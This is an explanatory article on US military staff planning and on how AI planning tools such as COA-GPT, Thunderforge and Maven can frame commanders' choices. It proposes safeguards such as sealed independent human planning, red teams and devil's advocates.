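# Independent planning by military staffs as a safeguard against AI-framed options

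## How a military staff produces options, and how a machine can frame them

Independent planning is a safeguard in which people in a military headquarters make their own plans instead of only judging those drafted by an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A commander usually chooses between a few candidate plans, so whoever writes them settles part of the choice in advance. Human staffs have always had that power, and an AI system that drafts plans takes over some of it. The proposed remedies (rival planning teams, red teams, devil's advocates) mostly predate such systems. Judging them requires knowing how a headquarters makes a plan.

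### The staff and the commander's intent

A staff is the group of officers and soldiers who gather information, draft plans and write orders for a commander, who alone decides. A US Army division has several brigades and usually more than ten thousand soldiers. Some divisions are authorized more than 580 staff members, according to Harrell (2026) in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a paper on planning in large-scale combat operations (LSCO). Few of them plan full time. The plans cell, which looks beyond the next fight, has nine posts. The future operations cell, which prepares the next fight, has five, and a third cell runs the fight in progress. Harrell estimates that a properly manned plans cell can work through the whole planning process in about two days, but sometimes it has less time.

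Staffs organize this work around the commander's intent, a short statement of why the force is fighting and what the situation should look like when it has finished. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1*, a reference guide for staffs from December 2020, calls for three to five sentences covering purpose, key tasks and end state, clear enough for leaders two levels down to remember. They need it when the plan stops working. Barton (2025), in *MDMP & Risk*, therefore advises commanders to keep named routes and objectives out of the key tasks, since a subordinate who finds a bridge destroyed must still know what to do. Barton, an Army major who trains captains, cites the D-Day airborne landings, in which units blocked the approaches to Utah Beach even though very few had landed in their intended drop zones.

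### From mission to order in seven steps

The US Army's method for getting from a mission to an order is the military decision-making process (MDMP). It has seven steps.

1. Receipt of mission. A higher headquarters sends an order, or a warning that one is coming. The staff collects maps, orders and current estimates and divides up the time. As a rule the headquarters keeps a third of it and leaves two-thirds to its subordinate units.
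2. Mission analysis. The staff works out what the problem is. It studies enemy and terrain, lists tasks, constraints, facts and assumptions, and proposes a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for judging plans. The commander approves these and issues the intent, with guidance for further planning.
3. Course of action development. A course of action (COA) is one candidate plan for carrying out the mission, which the staff offers to the commander beside others. Each COA gets a sketch and a short statement of who does what, when, where and why.
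4. COA analysis. The staff war-games each COA, playing through friendly action, enemy reaction and friendly counteraction in turns.
5. COA comparison. The staff weighs the COAs against one another using the criteria from step 2.
6. COA approval. The commander chooses.
7. Orders production. The staff turns the choice into an order that subordinate units can carry out.

Staffs go back and forth between these steps and shorten them under time pressure. The quickest way to save time is for the commander to order a single course of action (COA), which leaves nothing to compare. The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0), the parent manual for the process since 2022, suggests spending 30 percent of the available time on mission analysis and 20 percent on COA development. In the U.S. Army's *Planning*, an observer of newly formed staffs complains that they jump right to COA development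 instead. This matters because most of what can frame a decision enters during mission analysis.

### Five tests for a course of action

A COA must pass five tests to be worth a commander's time. In the wording of the U.S. Army guide, it is feasible if the force can accomplish it within available resources, and acceptable if it is worth the cost or risk. It is suitable if it solves the problem and is legal and ethical. It is distinguishable if it differs significantly from the other solutions, and complete if it contains the critical aspects of solving the problem from start to finish. The list has been stable. Brender (2025), in *Risk-Decision Methodology*, names the same five as current Army doctrine, and so does Marine Corps University's *5-13 Pos Eval Criteria*, a training page for Marine planners. Joint doctrine, which covers all the services, also requires the most senior field headquarters,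 the combatant commands, to provide multiple feasible options for decisions by the Secretary of Defense. The revision of the 2011 edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* introduced this requirement.

A staff applies four of the five tests to one plan at a time and uses the fifth, distinguishability, to compare plans with each other. None of the tests shows whether an option is missing from the set.

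Even the comparison of plans is weaker in practice than on paper. Brender, a retired major who taught the process, describes staffs that are used to producing the one plan the commander has directed "with two throwaways". He thinks this is wasteful because a sound plan the commander rejects can still serve as a fallback or the basis for a deception. To produce real alternatives, he recommends listing the risks to the mission and finding more than one way to counter each. For instance, planners might counter enemy air defences with artillery fire or a diversion. If they can think of only one counter to a risk, their plans will all be versions of the same idea.

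### A river, three plans and a fourth

In an invented example, a division attacking eastwards must cross a river that runs from north to south. There is a road bridge in the south of its sector, and in the north the banks are low enough for engineers to lay a floating bridge. The staff gives the higher headquarters' order, the maps and the intelligence reports to an AI planner, meaning any AI system that drafts, compares or recommends courses of action.

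The AI planner returns three plans. The division can cross in the north tonight, at dawn behind an artillery bombardment, or the following night, when more bridging equipment will have arrived. All three rest on the assumption that the southern bridge is unusable, which is based on a two-day-old damage report.

A team of human planners asks who saw the damage to the southern bridge and how much weight it would still bear. These questions lead them to a fourth plan, in which engineers inspect and shore up the bridge and one brigade crosses there while activity in the north distracts the enemy. The machine's three plans differ from each other only in timing, but this one is a rival option because it has a different main idea and makes a different assumption. It may turn out to be the worst of the four, since the bridge may really be down.

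The three plans would probably have passed the test of distinguishability. A night crossing and a dawn bombardment call for different preparations and carry different dangers, and the staff decides what counts as "significantly" different. The plans fail Brender's standard because all three use the same counter to the river, the floating bridge, on different timetables.

### Four points where a plan takes its frame

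Machine framing occurs when an AI system shapes a decision through the problem statement, assumptions, options or criteria it supplies. Any one of these can shape the decision on its own.

The problem statement comes first. The Army guide warns that "how the problem is formulated leads to particular solutions". In the river example, if the statement reads "the division must build a crossing before the enemy's reserve arrives", the staff has already settled on bridging equipment and has only the timing left to decide. If it reads "the division must get two brigades onto the far bank before the enemy's reserve arrives", the staff can also consider using an existing bridge. Staffs tend to treat the problem statement as a formality. Barton twice watched a commander berate a staff over one that the presenting officers had wanted to skip, and as a junior officer did not understand why anyone cared.

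Assumptions are harder to see once they are in place. Under Army doctrine, leaders may treat an assumption as a fact as long as it is likely to be true and planning cannot continue without it. The U.S. Army guide adds that an unstated assumption may prove more dangerous than a stated one that turns out wrong, and that a broad assumption usually hides smaller ones. In its example, a commander expects a battalion from the United States within 30 days, which assumes time to load, working ports, decent weather and no enemy interference. "The southern bridge is unusable" likewise assumes that the report was right, that engineers cannot repair the damage in time, and that the bridge will not carry even light vehicles. Barton would have staffs list an assumption only if it presents a challenge or an opportunity, where an opportunity is something that would greatly help the mission if the assumption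 proved false. The assumption about the bridge belongs on that list, but somebody must first notice that the three plans depend on it.

People bring hidden assumptions too, and a machine can expose them. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* describes a war game at the Army's Command and General Staff College in which a large language model, an AI system that generates text, determined the result of each turn. In one turn, a battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model put friendly strength at 75 percent and enemy strength at 40 percent afterwards, which the staff thought far too optimistic. The model's result reflected fully available air and artillery support, as the scenario allowed, while the planners had assumed weak support without noticing. When they reran the turn with weak support, friendly strength fell to 55 percent. The wording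 of the prompt also affected results. A prompt that spelled out every friendly action kept producing outcomes that favoured the friendly side, while a shorter one gave results the staff found more realistic. This was one classroom exercise, and realism was judged by the staff themselves, so it is weak evidence of how often either effect occurs.

The third point is the set of options itself, which human commanders also narrow. A commander's planning guidance normally names courses of action the staff should examine and rules out others, so that nobody wastes effort on them. But the staff knows what the commander has excluded and can argue against those exclusions. An AI planner that produces three plans does not list the ones it never generated, unless its designers or users have asked for something of the kind.

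Staffs use the criteria for comparing COAs last, but the Army has them write the criteria during mission analysis, before any COA exists, to keep people from choosing criteria that favour the COA they prefer. Marine Corps University's *4-58 COA Eval Criteria* explains that Marine commanders likewise set theirs before the war game. An AI planner that delivers plans and criteria together undoes this precaution. The Army guide also notes that a criterion on which all the COAs score the same does not help the decision maker. In the river case, "does the plan depend on a single crossing site?" is such a criterion, because all three plans do. A staff that dropped it would lose the best clue to what the plans have in common.

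Officers disagree about whether the criteria for comparing plans must be measurable. Under the Army guide they should be, and Brender would leave out anything one cannot count, such as the enemy's will. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, the Italian officer Gallitelli (2025) sees danger in that, citing the American use of enemy body counts to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the figures, and by one later history only 2 percent of American commanders thought the measure effective. Numbers make plans easier to compare, especially for software, but they also bias the comparison towards whatever can be counted. For example, the hours until the first battalion is across are easier to compute than the enemy's surprise at seeing tanks on a bridge that both sides had written off.

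The four points mostly do not check one another. Barton argues that the problem statement, the first estimate of risks and the criteria are nearly the same list in different formats, and that the same people should write them together. That is efficient, but an error in one will probably appear in all of them. An officer who checks the criteria against the problem statement will then find that they agree even when both are wrong.

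### A careful choice inside a frame

Suppose the staff screens the machine's three plans, A, B and C, war-games each one and scores them for speed and casualties. The commander then picks the dawn crossing for good reasons. This work raises the chance of picking the best of the three. But the commander can't pick plan D, which uses the southern bridge, unless someone proposes it, so the machine's options still frame even a careful decision.

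A framed decision can still be a good one. Every plan leaves things out, and a staff that reopened every assumption would never issue an order. If the bridge is down, the AI planner has saved everyone some hours. The frame leaves the commander worse off only if the bridge is usable and the plan that crosses it is better than the other three. Whether that is worth checking depends on what it would take, which in this case might be one reconnaissance patrol.

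The MDMP has its own remedy, since staffs are supposed to question their assumptions throughout, and the war game in COA analysis gives them a good occasion to do so. But Harrell reports that in the large exercises where Army trainers observe division staffs, the staffs typically skip COA analysis and go from COA development to choosing targets.

### Two biases and four safeguards

Anchoring is the pull of the first answer people see on their later judgments, and it can distort what they think of. A planner who has read "dawn" in the machine's plan and then debates whether to start at five or at six is probably anchored. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own contrary evidence, and it can distort how people use what they already know. For example, an officer may have a photograph of trucks on the southern bridge and still accept a machine's plan that leaves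 the bridge out.

The safeguards aim, to varying degrees, for independent generation, in which a staff produces options without seeing or being influenced by the options theirs will later compete with.

- Planning first. The staff drafts its own COAs, or at least its own problem statement and assumptions, before anyone opens the machine's output.
- Parallel human planning. A separate team of people works on the same problem at the same time as the AI planner. (The Army's own term "parallel planning" means something else, namely two levels of command planning the same operation at nearly the same time.) The Army guide already allows a staff to split into teams with one COA each, and counts it as a drawback that no team knows what the others are doing. As a check on a machine, that ignorance is the useful part.
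- Red team. A group has the task of challenging a plan's assumptions or offering alternatives. Some headquarters say "red cell", a name that can also mean a group playing the enemy.
- Devil's advocate. One person argues against the favoured plan, whatever that person believes.

Dialectical inquiry is related to devil's advocacy but demands more. Staff must develop a full counter-plan from opposing assumptions and debate it against the first plan. In the river example, a devil's advocate would criticize the plan to cross at dawn, while dialectical inquiry would require someone to work out a plan to cross by the southern bridge.

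All of this takes people and time. Spare planning capacity is the trained planners and time a headquarters has left for a second plan after its required work is done. A headquarters can separately test whether those planners can still manage without the machine. One way is a degraded-mode exercise, in which a staff must work without some or all of its digital tools.

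## Where AI planning tools enter the staff's work

How much an AI system can frame a decision is limited by the step at which it enters the planning process. Software that only scores finished plans can frame the decision through its criteria, but software that reads the higher headquarters' order can frame it from the problem statement onwards. Armed forces publish little about which steps their tools perform. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note that secrecy makes it hard to judge how far any country has got, and they propose their own design. Park works for South Korea's defence ministry and Kim for its defence research agency. The design has not been fielded, but it covers every step from raw intelligence to ranked plans.

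### A South Korean design, step by step

The system takes in the higher headquarters' order and a stream of images, video, speech and text from surveillance. It first uses simple rules to mark out the area where the unit will fight and the surrounding area that could affect it. It then overlays roads, rivers, high ground, obstacles and weather on one map.

Next, the system estimates where the enemy is. It starts from a template of how enemy doctrine arranges a force, with command posts on high ground along the main axis of attack and artillery behind hills. It fits the template to the real terrain and adds the units that sensors have found. A generative model then fills in the units nobody has seen. Solid lines on the map mark observed units and dashed lines mark estimated ones, so a planner can see which positions are assumptions. But a score computed from the map will not preserve this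 distinction unless someone designs it to. The system then uses the map to generate several things the enemy might do and picks the most likely.

For mission analysis, a large language model extracts the assigned tasks, purpose, constraints and desired end state from the order. It also extracts implied tasks, such as securing a road to reach an objective. Park and colleagues define these as tasks that commanders identify by their own judgment, yet their design has the model identify them. In the river example, the implied task "build a crossing" leads the staff to overlook the southern bridge. Park and colleagues want more precision in mission analysis than at any other step, because a poor analysis makes flawed plans likely.

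COA development comes next. In the authors' example, a battalion must take a hill and a road from an enemy with two companies and a platoon in front and roughly one more company behind. The authors say current AI can generate "all possible CoA options" from the usable routes, the enemy's positions and the battalion's own assets. At best, it can generate all the options its inputs allow. If the database lists a bridge as destroyed, even an exhaustive search will never return a plan that crosses it.

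The system then war-games each plan against the likeliest enemy action, so a plan that would work only against a less likely move gets no credit. The war-gaming model would train on plans identified as the best through tactical discussion, doctrine and past battles, which may count against an unorthodox plan. Finally, the system compares the plans by probability of success, expected losses and reliability, and recommends one.

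By then the system has influenced all four points of framing. Under the proposed design, humans must keep the final authority, and the system must justify its results to the commander and staff. Those justifications cover only the plans the system lists, and the design includes no requirement that anyone draft a plan first.

### COA-GPT: the staff states the problem and the machine drafts

COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army Research Laboratory, starts later in the process. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes the original version, in which the staff supplies the mission, the terrain, the forces on both sides and any planning assumptions, in text or partly as an image. The staff therefore writes the problem statement, and COA-GPT writes the options. Its standing instructions include short extracts from doctrine and tell it to produce as many plans as the commander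 wants. It must also explain why each of its own plans passes four of the Army's five tests (feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable). It meets the fifth, completeness, by giving every friendly unit a command.

The user picks a plan and amends it in ordinary language. The system simulates the plan and reports the results only after the commander approves the final version. This reverses the order of the military decision-making process (MDMP), in which the staff wargames the options before the commander approves one.

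The researchers tested the system in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, on a map with a north–south river and four bridges. Their mission text told the model to move the force across "via multiple bridges", and one sample plan was titled "Operation Multiple Bridges". They also awarded ten points for every unit that advanced over a bridge. The researchers had thus framed the problem for the model, and their scoring criteria matched the problem statement, as Barton's account of how staffs write criteria would predict. Someone who wanted to send the whole force over one bridge would have had to dispute the prompt. The test compared the system's scores with those of other software and of a human expert, who did slightly better than the system's best version. But the researchers requested one plan at a time, so the experiment could not show whether a commander would get options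 that really differ.

The current version had a larger trial at Project Convergence Capstone 6, an Army experiment at Fort Irwin, California, from 17 to 29 July 2026. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), leaders at several levels can now convey their intent by drawing on a shared map. The software generates options and now also helps the staff with COA comparison. The laboratory aims to cut planning from hours or days to seconds.

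Drawing is quick and may well reduce misunderstandings between people and software, but it shows places more easily than purposes. An arrow on a map marks a route, and Barton would keep routes out of the key tasks. If the software treats the arrow as a requirement, it will discard other routes before it drafts anything. The laboratory's announcement does not explain how the software interprets such marks or which language model it uses. The laboratory calls COA-GPT a testbed and plans to use soldiers' comments to shape the next version.

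### Thunderforge as drafter and as critic

Thunderforge serves much larger headquarters. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, awarded Scale AI a prototype contract for it in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Microsoft would supply the language model and the arms company Anduril a software platform, and that Indo-Pacific Command and European Command would get the system first. According to the unit's statement, quoted in Futurism's *AI Agent of Warfare*, planners would use it to "generate multiple courses of action" and run AI war games. These uses fall under COA development and COA analysis.

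beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which reproduces part of an IEEE Spectrum article, describes another use. Several AI agents, each acting as a digital staff officer, criticize war plans and flag weaknesses that the human planners missed. In this use, humans draft the plan first and Thunderforge acts as a red team. The same software can therefore frame a decision or check it, depending on who drafts first. Neither description includes a rule that humans must draft first, and Dan Tadross, Scale AI's head of public sector work, seems to have the other order in mind, since he wants operators to apply their judgment "to the options generated".

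The programme's lead, Bryce Goodman, concedes that a language model might offer a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A staff can catch that error without writing a rival plan, but a plan based on a two-day-old damage report is harder to catch because nothing in it looks absurd.

Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes Bob Stephenson, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's director of requirements and resources, calling an upcoming exercise the command's first use of online AI tools. In June 2025, the command tried some of Thunderforge's functions in a tabletop exercise. It also credits two other tools, Genesis and LM Navigator, with helping to generate courses of action faster in a 2025 experiment with allies.

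Scale AI advertises Thunderforge in *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's website that promises to cut "strategic and operational planning time by 36%". *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, relays a narrower claim from a Breaking Defense item on what seems to be the same Scale AI e-book. There the 36 percent applies only to mission analysis and comes from tests with control groups by an unnamed "leading defense research organization". If a staff spends 30 percent of its planning time on mission analysis, as the Army's manual suggests, finishing that step 36 percent sooner saves about 11 percent of the total.

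Neither version appears to have a public official source, so the figure remains a vendor's claim. Even the narrower version would matter for framing, because it would mean that planners use AI during mission analysis, which sets most of the frame, as well as for the drafting and war-gaming in the official description.

### Agent Network and the decision to decide

With Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, planning could start from a machine's alert instead of an order from a higher headquarters. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the US Defense Department's new name), AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The software influences both which problems reach the commander and which answers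 are offered, and it can shape the problem statement before a staff officer writes one.

The release names commanders as the audience and does not mention a staff that checks the options first. It stresses that Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. A commander can wait for the staff to work out another option, but waiting gives up much of the advertised advantage.

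It is unclear how much planning Agent Network does. The release is mostly about targeting, but the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which leads the project, claims a wider scope, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to hitting it. (Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) reported that the office took its new name in November 2026, with its programmes unchanged.) The department promises testing throughout development and fielding, so the launch does not mean that commands already plan with a finished product. Indo-Pacific, Southern and European Commands are partners in the project.

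### Maven: a shared picture with options attached

The software company Palantir builds Maven Smart System, which is in operational use. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the system had more than 50,000 users and served decision-makers from deployed operators to the President. The fullest public account is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington research institute. It describes a map that merges many sources of intelligence (179 at Central Command in 2024) and marks possible targets that AI has found in images.

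Maven probably influences planning mainly by shaping the staff's assumptions. When everyone works from the same map and it shows a bridge as destroyed, the planners, the targeting officers and the commander will all assume that it is. Analysts can review and correct the AI's labels, and a shared map also spreads their corrections quickly. European Command has gone furthest in relying on Maven. Stanley describes how the command turned it into a command and control system to replace its older shared display.

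For strikes, Maven also supplies options and criteria. A user selects a target, and the software proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Gallitelli warned about a bias toward criteria like these, which are easy to count. In a presentation that CSIS quotes, Stanley called this step "coming up with a course of action". But matching a weapon to a target is a much smaller task than drafting a candidate plan for a whole mission, so the phrase does not show that Maven drafts such plans.

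There is little evidence that AI planning tools enter the staff's work. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that list "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution" among Maven's basic capabilities. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. In a 2023 demonstration, Palantir showed an analyst asking an AI assistant for courses of action and then proceeding with parts of one on the same screen. The scenario was illustrative, and the functions were only planned at the time.

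NATO's operational headquarters bought Maven in 2025, and Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) described the purchase as planning software. NATO's own descriptions are broader. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), its training centre in Norway, called Maven NATO's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting. A deputy commander told Janes (2026) that the purpose was better "situational understanding and decision making" in all operational headquarters. Maven reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). NATO may now use it on classified networks for real missions as well as exercises, as Rozouvan (2026) also reported in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating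 capability with NATO*.

The only exercise use that the Joint Warfare Centre specifies is in Steadfast Deterrence 2026, where its staff used Maven to automate the exercise script and the opposing force's responses. This is not planning, but it could still matter to planners, because people who train against a machine-run enemy may come to assume that a real one would behave in similar ways.

The language model inside Maven can also change. Claude, made by the AI company Anthropic, powered the language functions in Maven's US version until 2026, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic and ordered its contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. CSIS could not establish which models would replace it. Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026) describes a command that had concentrated on one company's model and was hurrying to become "model-neutral".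 A new model may draft different options from the same order, and planners might not notice the change in framing.

### GenAI.mil and drafts that nobody labels

GenAI.mil is a general-purpose portal and has no fixed place in the planning process. Stanley reported 1.2 million users in May 2026 and more than 60,000 AI agents deployed through it. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) reported the addition of two more commercial chatbots in August. A planner could ask any of the portal's chatbots for a problem statement, a list of assumptions or three ways to cross a river.

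Security rules limit how staffs can use AI planning tools. Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, reported that the military version of ChatGPT can handle controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Planners may not paste a classified war plan into it, but they can use it for training scenarios, background research and general ideas. The Pentagon's AI office describes the platform that offers ChatGPT as also covering higher classification levels.

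A chatbot's framing would be the hardest to detect. With a dedicated planning tool, the staff at least knows which plans came from the machine. A chatbot's answer goes to one officer, who may rewrite it and present it at the meeting as their own suggestion. A team set up to plan independently could take in the chatbot's ideas this way without knowing it.

### No published rule puts the human plan first

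The table places each system at its steps in the MDMP. The points of framing are inferences from the published descriptions.

| System | Status in late 2026 | Steps | Points of framing | Who sees the output first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' design | Proposal | Mission analysis to COA comparison | All four | Commander and staff |
| COA-GPT | Experiment | COA development to comparison | Options, criteria | Whoever entered the mission |
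| Thunderforge | Prototype contract; vendor reports use at two commands | COA development and analysis; perhaps mission analysis | Options, assumptions | Planners |
| Agent Network | Launched, in development | Before mission analysis; options for decision | Problem statement, options | Commanders |
| Maven Smart System | Fielded in US and NATO headquarters | Mission analysis; choice of strikes | Assumptions; for strikes, options and criteria | Operators and analysts |
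| GenAI.mil | Fielded | Any | Any | The individual user |

None of the published workflows requires people to write an option before they see the machine's. Using Thunderforge to critique plans comes closest, since a plan must exist first. Local rules at individual headquarters or classified instructions may include such a requirement.

The South Korean paper, the Army laboratory and the Pentagon all describe tools that offer options and leave the choice to humans, and there is little reason to doubt that the builders intend this. But these descriptions do not show how staffs use the tools. A planner with Thunderforge might write a full mission analysis before opening it, or might open it first and edit what it offers, and both would fit the official account. M.L.R. Smith's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) reports that some 550 people used Maven at the Joint Warfare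 Centre. That figure does not show how many of them ever rejected all the options on the screen and asked for another. The Army Research Laboratory's list of questions for future work still includes how generative AI changes the responsibilities of planning staffs. A headquarters could answer part of that question from its own files, by comparing when the software first displayed a plan with when the staff saved its first problem statement.

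## What makes a rival plan independent of the machine

A rival plan is independent of the machine only to the extent that the staff got both its ideas and its inputs from somewhere else. A planning team may never look at the machine's options and still start from a list of tasks that the same machine extracted from the order an hour earlier. File dates can show that a staff wrote its problem statement before the software displayed a plan, but they don't show where the staff got its material.

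Talbert (2026), in *The Triage Trap*, distinguishes options that people see but weigh wrongly from options that never reach them. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, writes about targeting, but the distinction also holds for planning. Learning to doubt the machine's recommendation helps officers weigh the options they see, but it doesn't help them find the missing ones. Staffs can try to find those without the machine's help by planning before they see its options or in parallel with it, whereas red teams and devil's advocates start from an existing plan.

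### Planning first and sealing the result

A headquarters could put this procedure together from methods its officers already know.

1. The staff receives the higher headquarters' order and the original intelligence reports. The AI planner may run at the same time, but nobody opens its output.
2. Each planner writes down the problem, the main assumptions and at least one idea for a plan, alone and before any discussion.
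3. The group compares notes and agrees on a problem statement, assumptions, criteria and one or more sketched COAs.
4. An officer outside the group stores a dated copy that the planners cannot change.
5. The staff opens the machine's output and lists the differences. Planners may now revise their own plan, but the sealed copy stays on file.

The solitary writing in step 2 comes from the *Red Team Handbook* of the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS), where the US Army taught red teaming until 2021. The handbook calls the exercise Think-Write-Share and recommends it to limit the influence of fast talkers and "the highest paid person's opinion". In another of its exercises, Dot Voting, people first write their answers anonymously on index cards.

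Marine expeditionary units, which must be able to begin a mission within six hours, protect their staff's judgment in a similar way. Under the U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process* (2026), each staff officer judges the candidate plans independently, and the mission commander speaks last to avoid influencing the officers. A headquarters could also withhold the AI planner's output until the officers have spoken. The Marine rule applies only when officers evaluate plans they have all seen, so a staff that wants new options would have to apply it earlier.

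Talbert proposes a weaker form of separation for targeting. The analyst sees the machine's recommendation and records a judgment before the software shows its confidence score, so a figure such as "94 percent" can't decide that judgment. But the analyst already knows which target the machine recommended, and a planner following the same procedure would already have seen the machine's plan.

Sealing needs no extra people, but it takes up some of the time the machine would have saved. Three officers of a brigade in the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute, report that their staff took about 23 hours to produce each order in a recent exercise. By the Army's rule of thumb, mission analysis and course of action development take up half of the planning time. On that schedule, a staff that finished both by hand before opening the machine's output would wait about eleven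 and a half hours. If it sealed only its mission analysis, it would wait about seven hours. If it sealed only a one-page list of assumptions, it might wait one hour.

The main remaining dependence is that the same people then judge both plans. They may drift towards the machine's version, which is why the sealed copy matters. They may also write only a token plan because they know the machine will produce a better-looking one.

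Delaying a staff's access to the machine is not enough to make its plan independent. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 war game at the US Army War College in which the organizers discouraged one team from using its AI system at the start. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked the system for a solution. The system's plan ignored resource limits, and the players took thirty minutes to notice. Even then, one of them objected that "the machine said it was okay."

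### A separate team of people

In parallel human planning, two teams receive the same order at the same time. One works with the AI planner and the other without it, and neither sees the other's work until both have finished. Someone must also answer both teams' factual questions, ideally in writing and with the same answers for both teams.

Comparing the rival plan with the machine's needs its own procedure. The UFMCS handbook includes one for disputes between competing views, called Team A/Team B. Each team presents its argument, logic, key assumptions and key evidence in the same format, and a jury of peers questions both teams. The common format would help here because the machine's plan might otherwise be chosen for its presentation.

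Of the four practices, this one takes the most staff time. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a trial with nearly this layout at the Army's Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students with minimal AI support completed a mission analysis in about five hours, while two students with AI agents completed one in two hours. The larger team used about 70 person-hours and the smaller team 4, before anyone had drafted a COA. A division's plans cell has nine posts and could hardly field a second team of fourteen.

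The Marine manual tells commanders to consider whether they have enough staff for separate planning cells. Some specialists are so scarce that they serve several cells at once. Those cells normally plan different missions. If two cells planned the same mission, a specialist they shared, such as a logistics officer, would carry ideas from one to the other.

Even two teams that never meet share the same schooling, doctrine and picture of the enemy. They also follow the same commander's guidance. A commander who has already looked at the machine's options may pass them on, without mentioning the machine, in what sounds like ordinary guidance, such as "Concentrate on the northern sites."

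### A red team that reviews a finished plan

A red team usually sees a plan before it sees the evidence behind it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) describes how the team can work back from the plan to the evidence. In an assumptions review, the team marks every assumption the plan states, then looks for unstated ones, often signalled by phrases like "typically" or "would have to be". For each assumption, it asks how confident the planners are, what evidence they have, when the assumption would fail and what would then happen to the plan. It then rates the assumption as supported, caveated or unsupported.

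The handbook's argument mapping starts from the plan's main conclusion. The team writes each claim on a slip of paper and arranges the slips to show which claims support which. The method suits a machine's plan because a fluent justification can hide a missing step, which becomes obvious when it leaves a gap between two slips.

According to the handbook, a team should have four to eight people, ideally six, and formal techniques can take several hours. Six people working four hours would use 24 person-hours, about a third of what the fourteen students spent. The team also needs a sponsor with the authority to act on its findings. Trained people are scarce. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, found 235 red-team positions listed across the whole US Army, including the National Guard and Reserve, in September 2024.

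A red team takes its agenda from the plan it reviews. If it reviews three plans that share an assumption, it has a good chance of finding that assumption, which is its job. It is less likely to produce a fourth plan unless its sponsor asks for one. A red cell that only plays the enemy helps even less. Gerber (2026), in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*, points out that a plan can do well in a war game while resting on faulty assumptions about allies or supplies. Gerber, a RAND researcher, served on US Central Command's red team in 2012 and 2013.

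Experts disagree on how separate a red team should be from the planners. In a 2016 note quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted red teams to be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff, with a different chain of approval for their products. Oren reports that most red teams now sit inside intelligence sections, and would rather have their members work as planners from start to finish. This would let them influence the problem statement while it is still easy to change. But it would also give them a stake in the plan, and according to the UK handbook, an outsider's main advantage is having none. Separation seems more valuable as a check on a machine, particularly if the intelligence section uses the same AI tools as the planners.

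### A devil's advocate

UFMCS asks the devil's advocate to try to prove the opposite of the favoured position, using new evidence as well as evidence that the planners had but ignored. If the favoured position is "the bridge is unusable", the advocate makes the best case that the bridge will carry traffic. This is more demanding than raising objections. The advocate attacks the original position only after making the opposite case, looking for faulty reasons, missing reasons and unstated assumptions.

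One person can play devil's advocate in an afternoon or, for a single assumption, during a meeting. The UK handbook lists devil's advocacy among the quick techniques for people who have no formal red team. Of the four practices, it takes the least effort but depends most on the machine, because the advocate sees the favoured plan first and takes the subject of the argument from it. Arguing against an attack at dawn, for example, does not give the commander another plan.

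A devil's advocate who reverses a plan's recommendation produces criticism, but reversing one of its assumptions can lead to a rival option. A headquarters that can spare only one person could have that person pick the assumption that would change the plan most if it proved false.

### Where the machine's influence leaks in

All four practices can look independent on an organization chart and still receive the machine's framing through their inputs. This can happen even when officers are careful. The brigade staff from the 101st Airborne refused to let AI write courses of action, and the lead planner built them by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer. But AI tools had already extracted the tasks, constraints and deadlines from the division's order and drafted the mission analysis.

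The officers checked these drafts and caught wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that coordinate movement), invented control measures and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. A careful reader can find such mistakes by comparing the draft with the order or measuring the route again. A task or assumption that the software leaves out is harder to catch because nothing on the page looks wrong. The hand-drawn COAs therefore still depended on the machine's account of the problem, even though they were independent of any machine-made COA.

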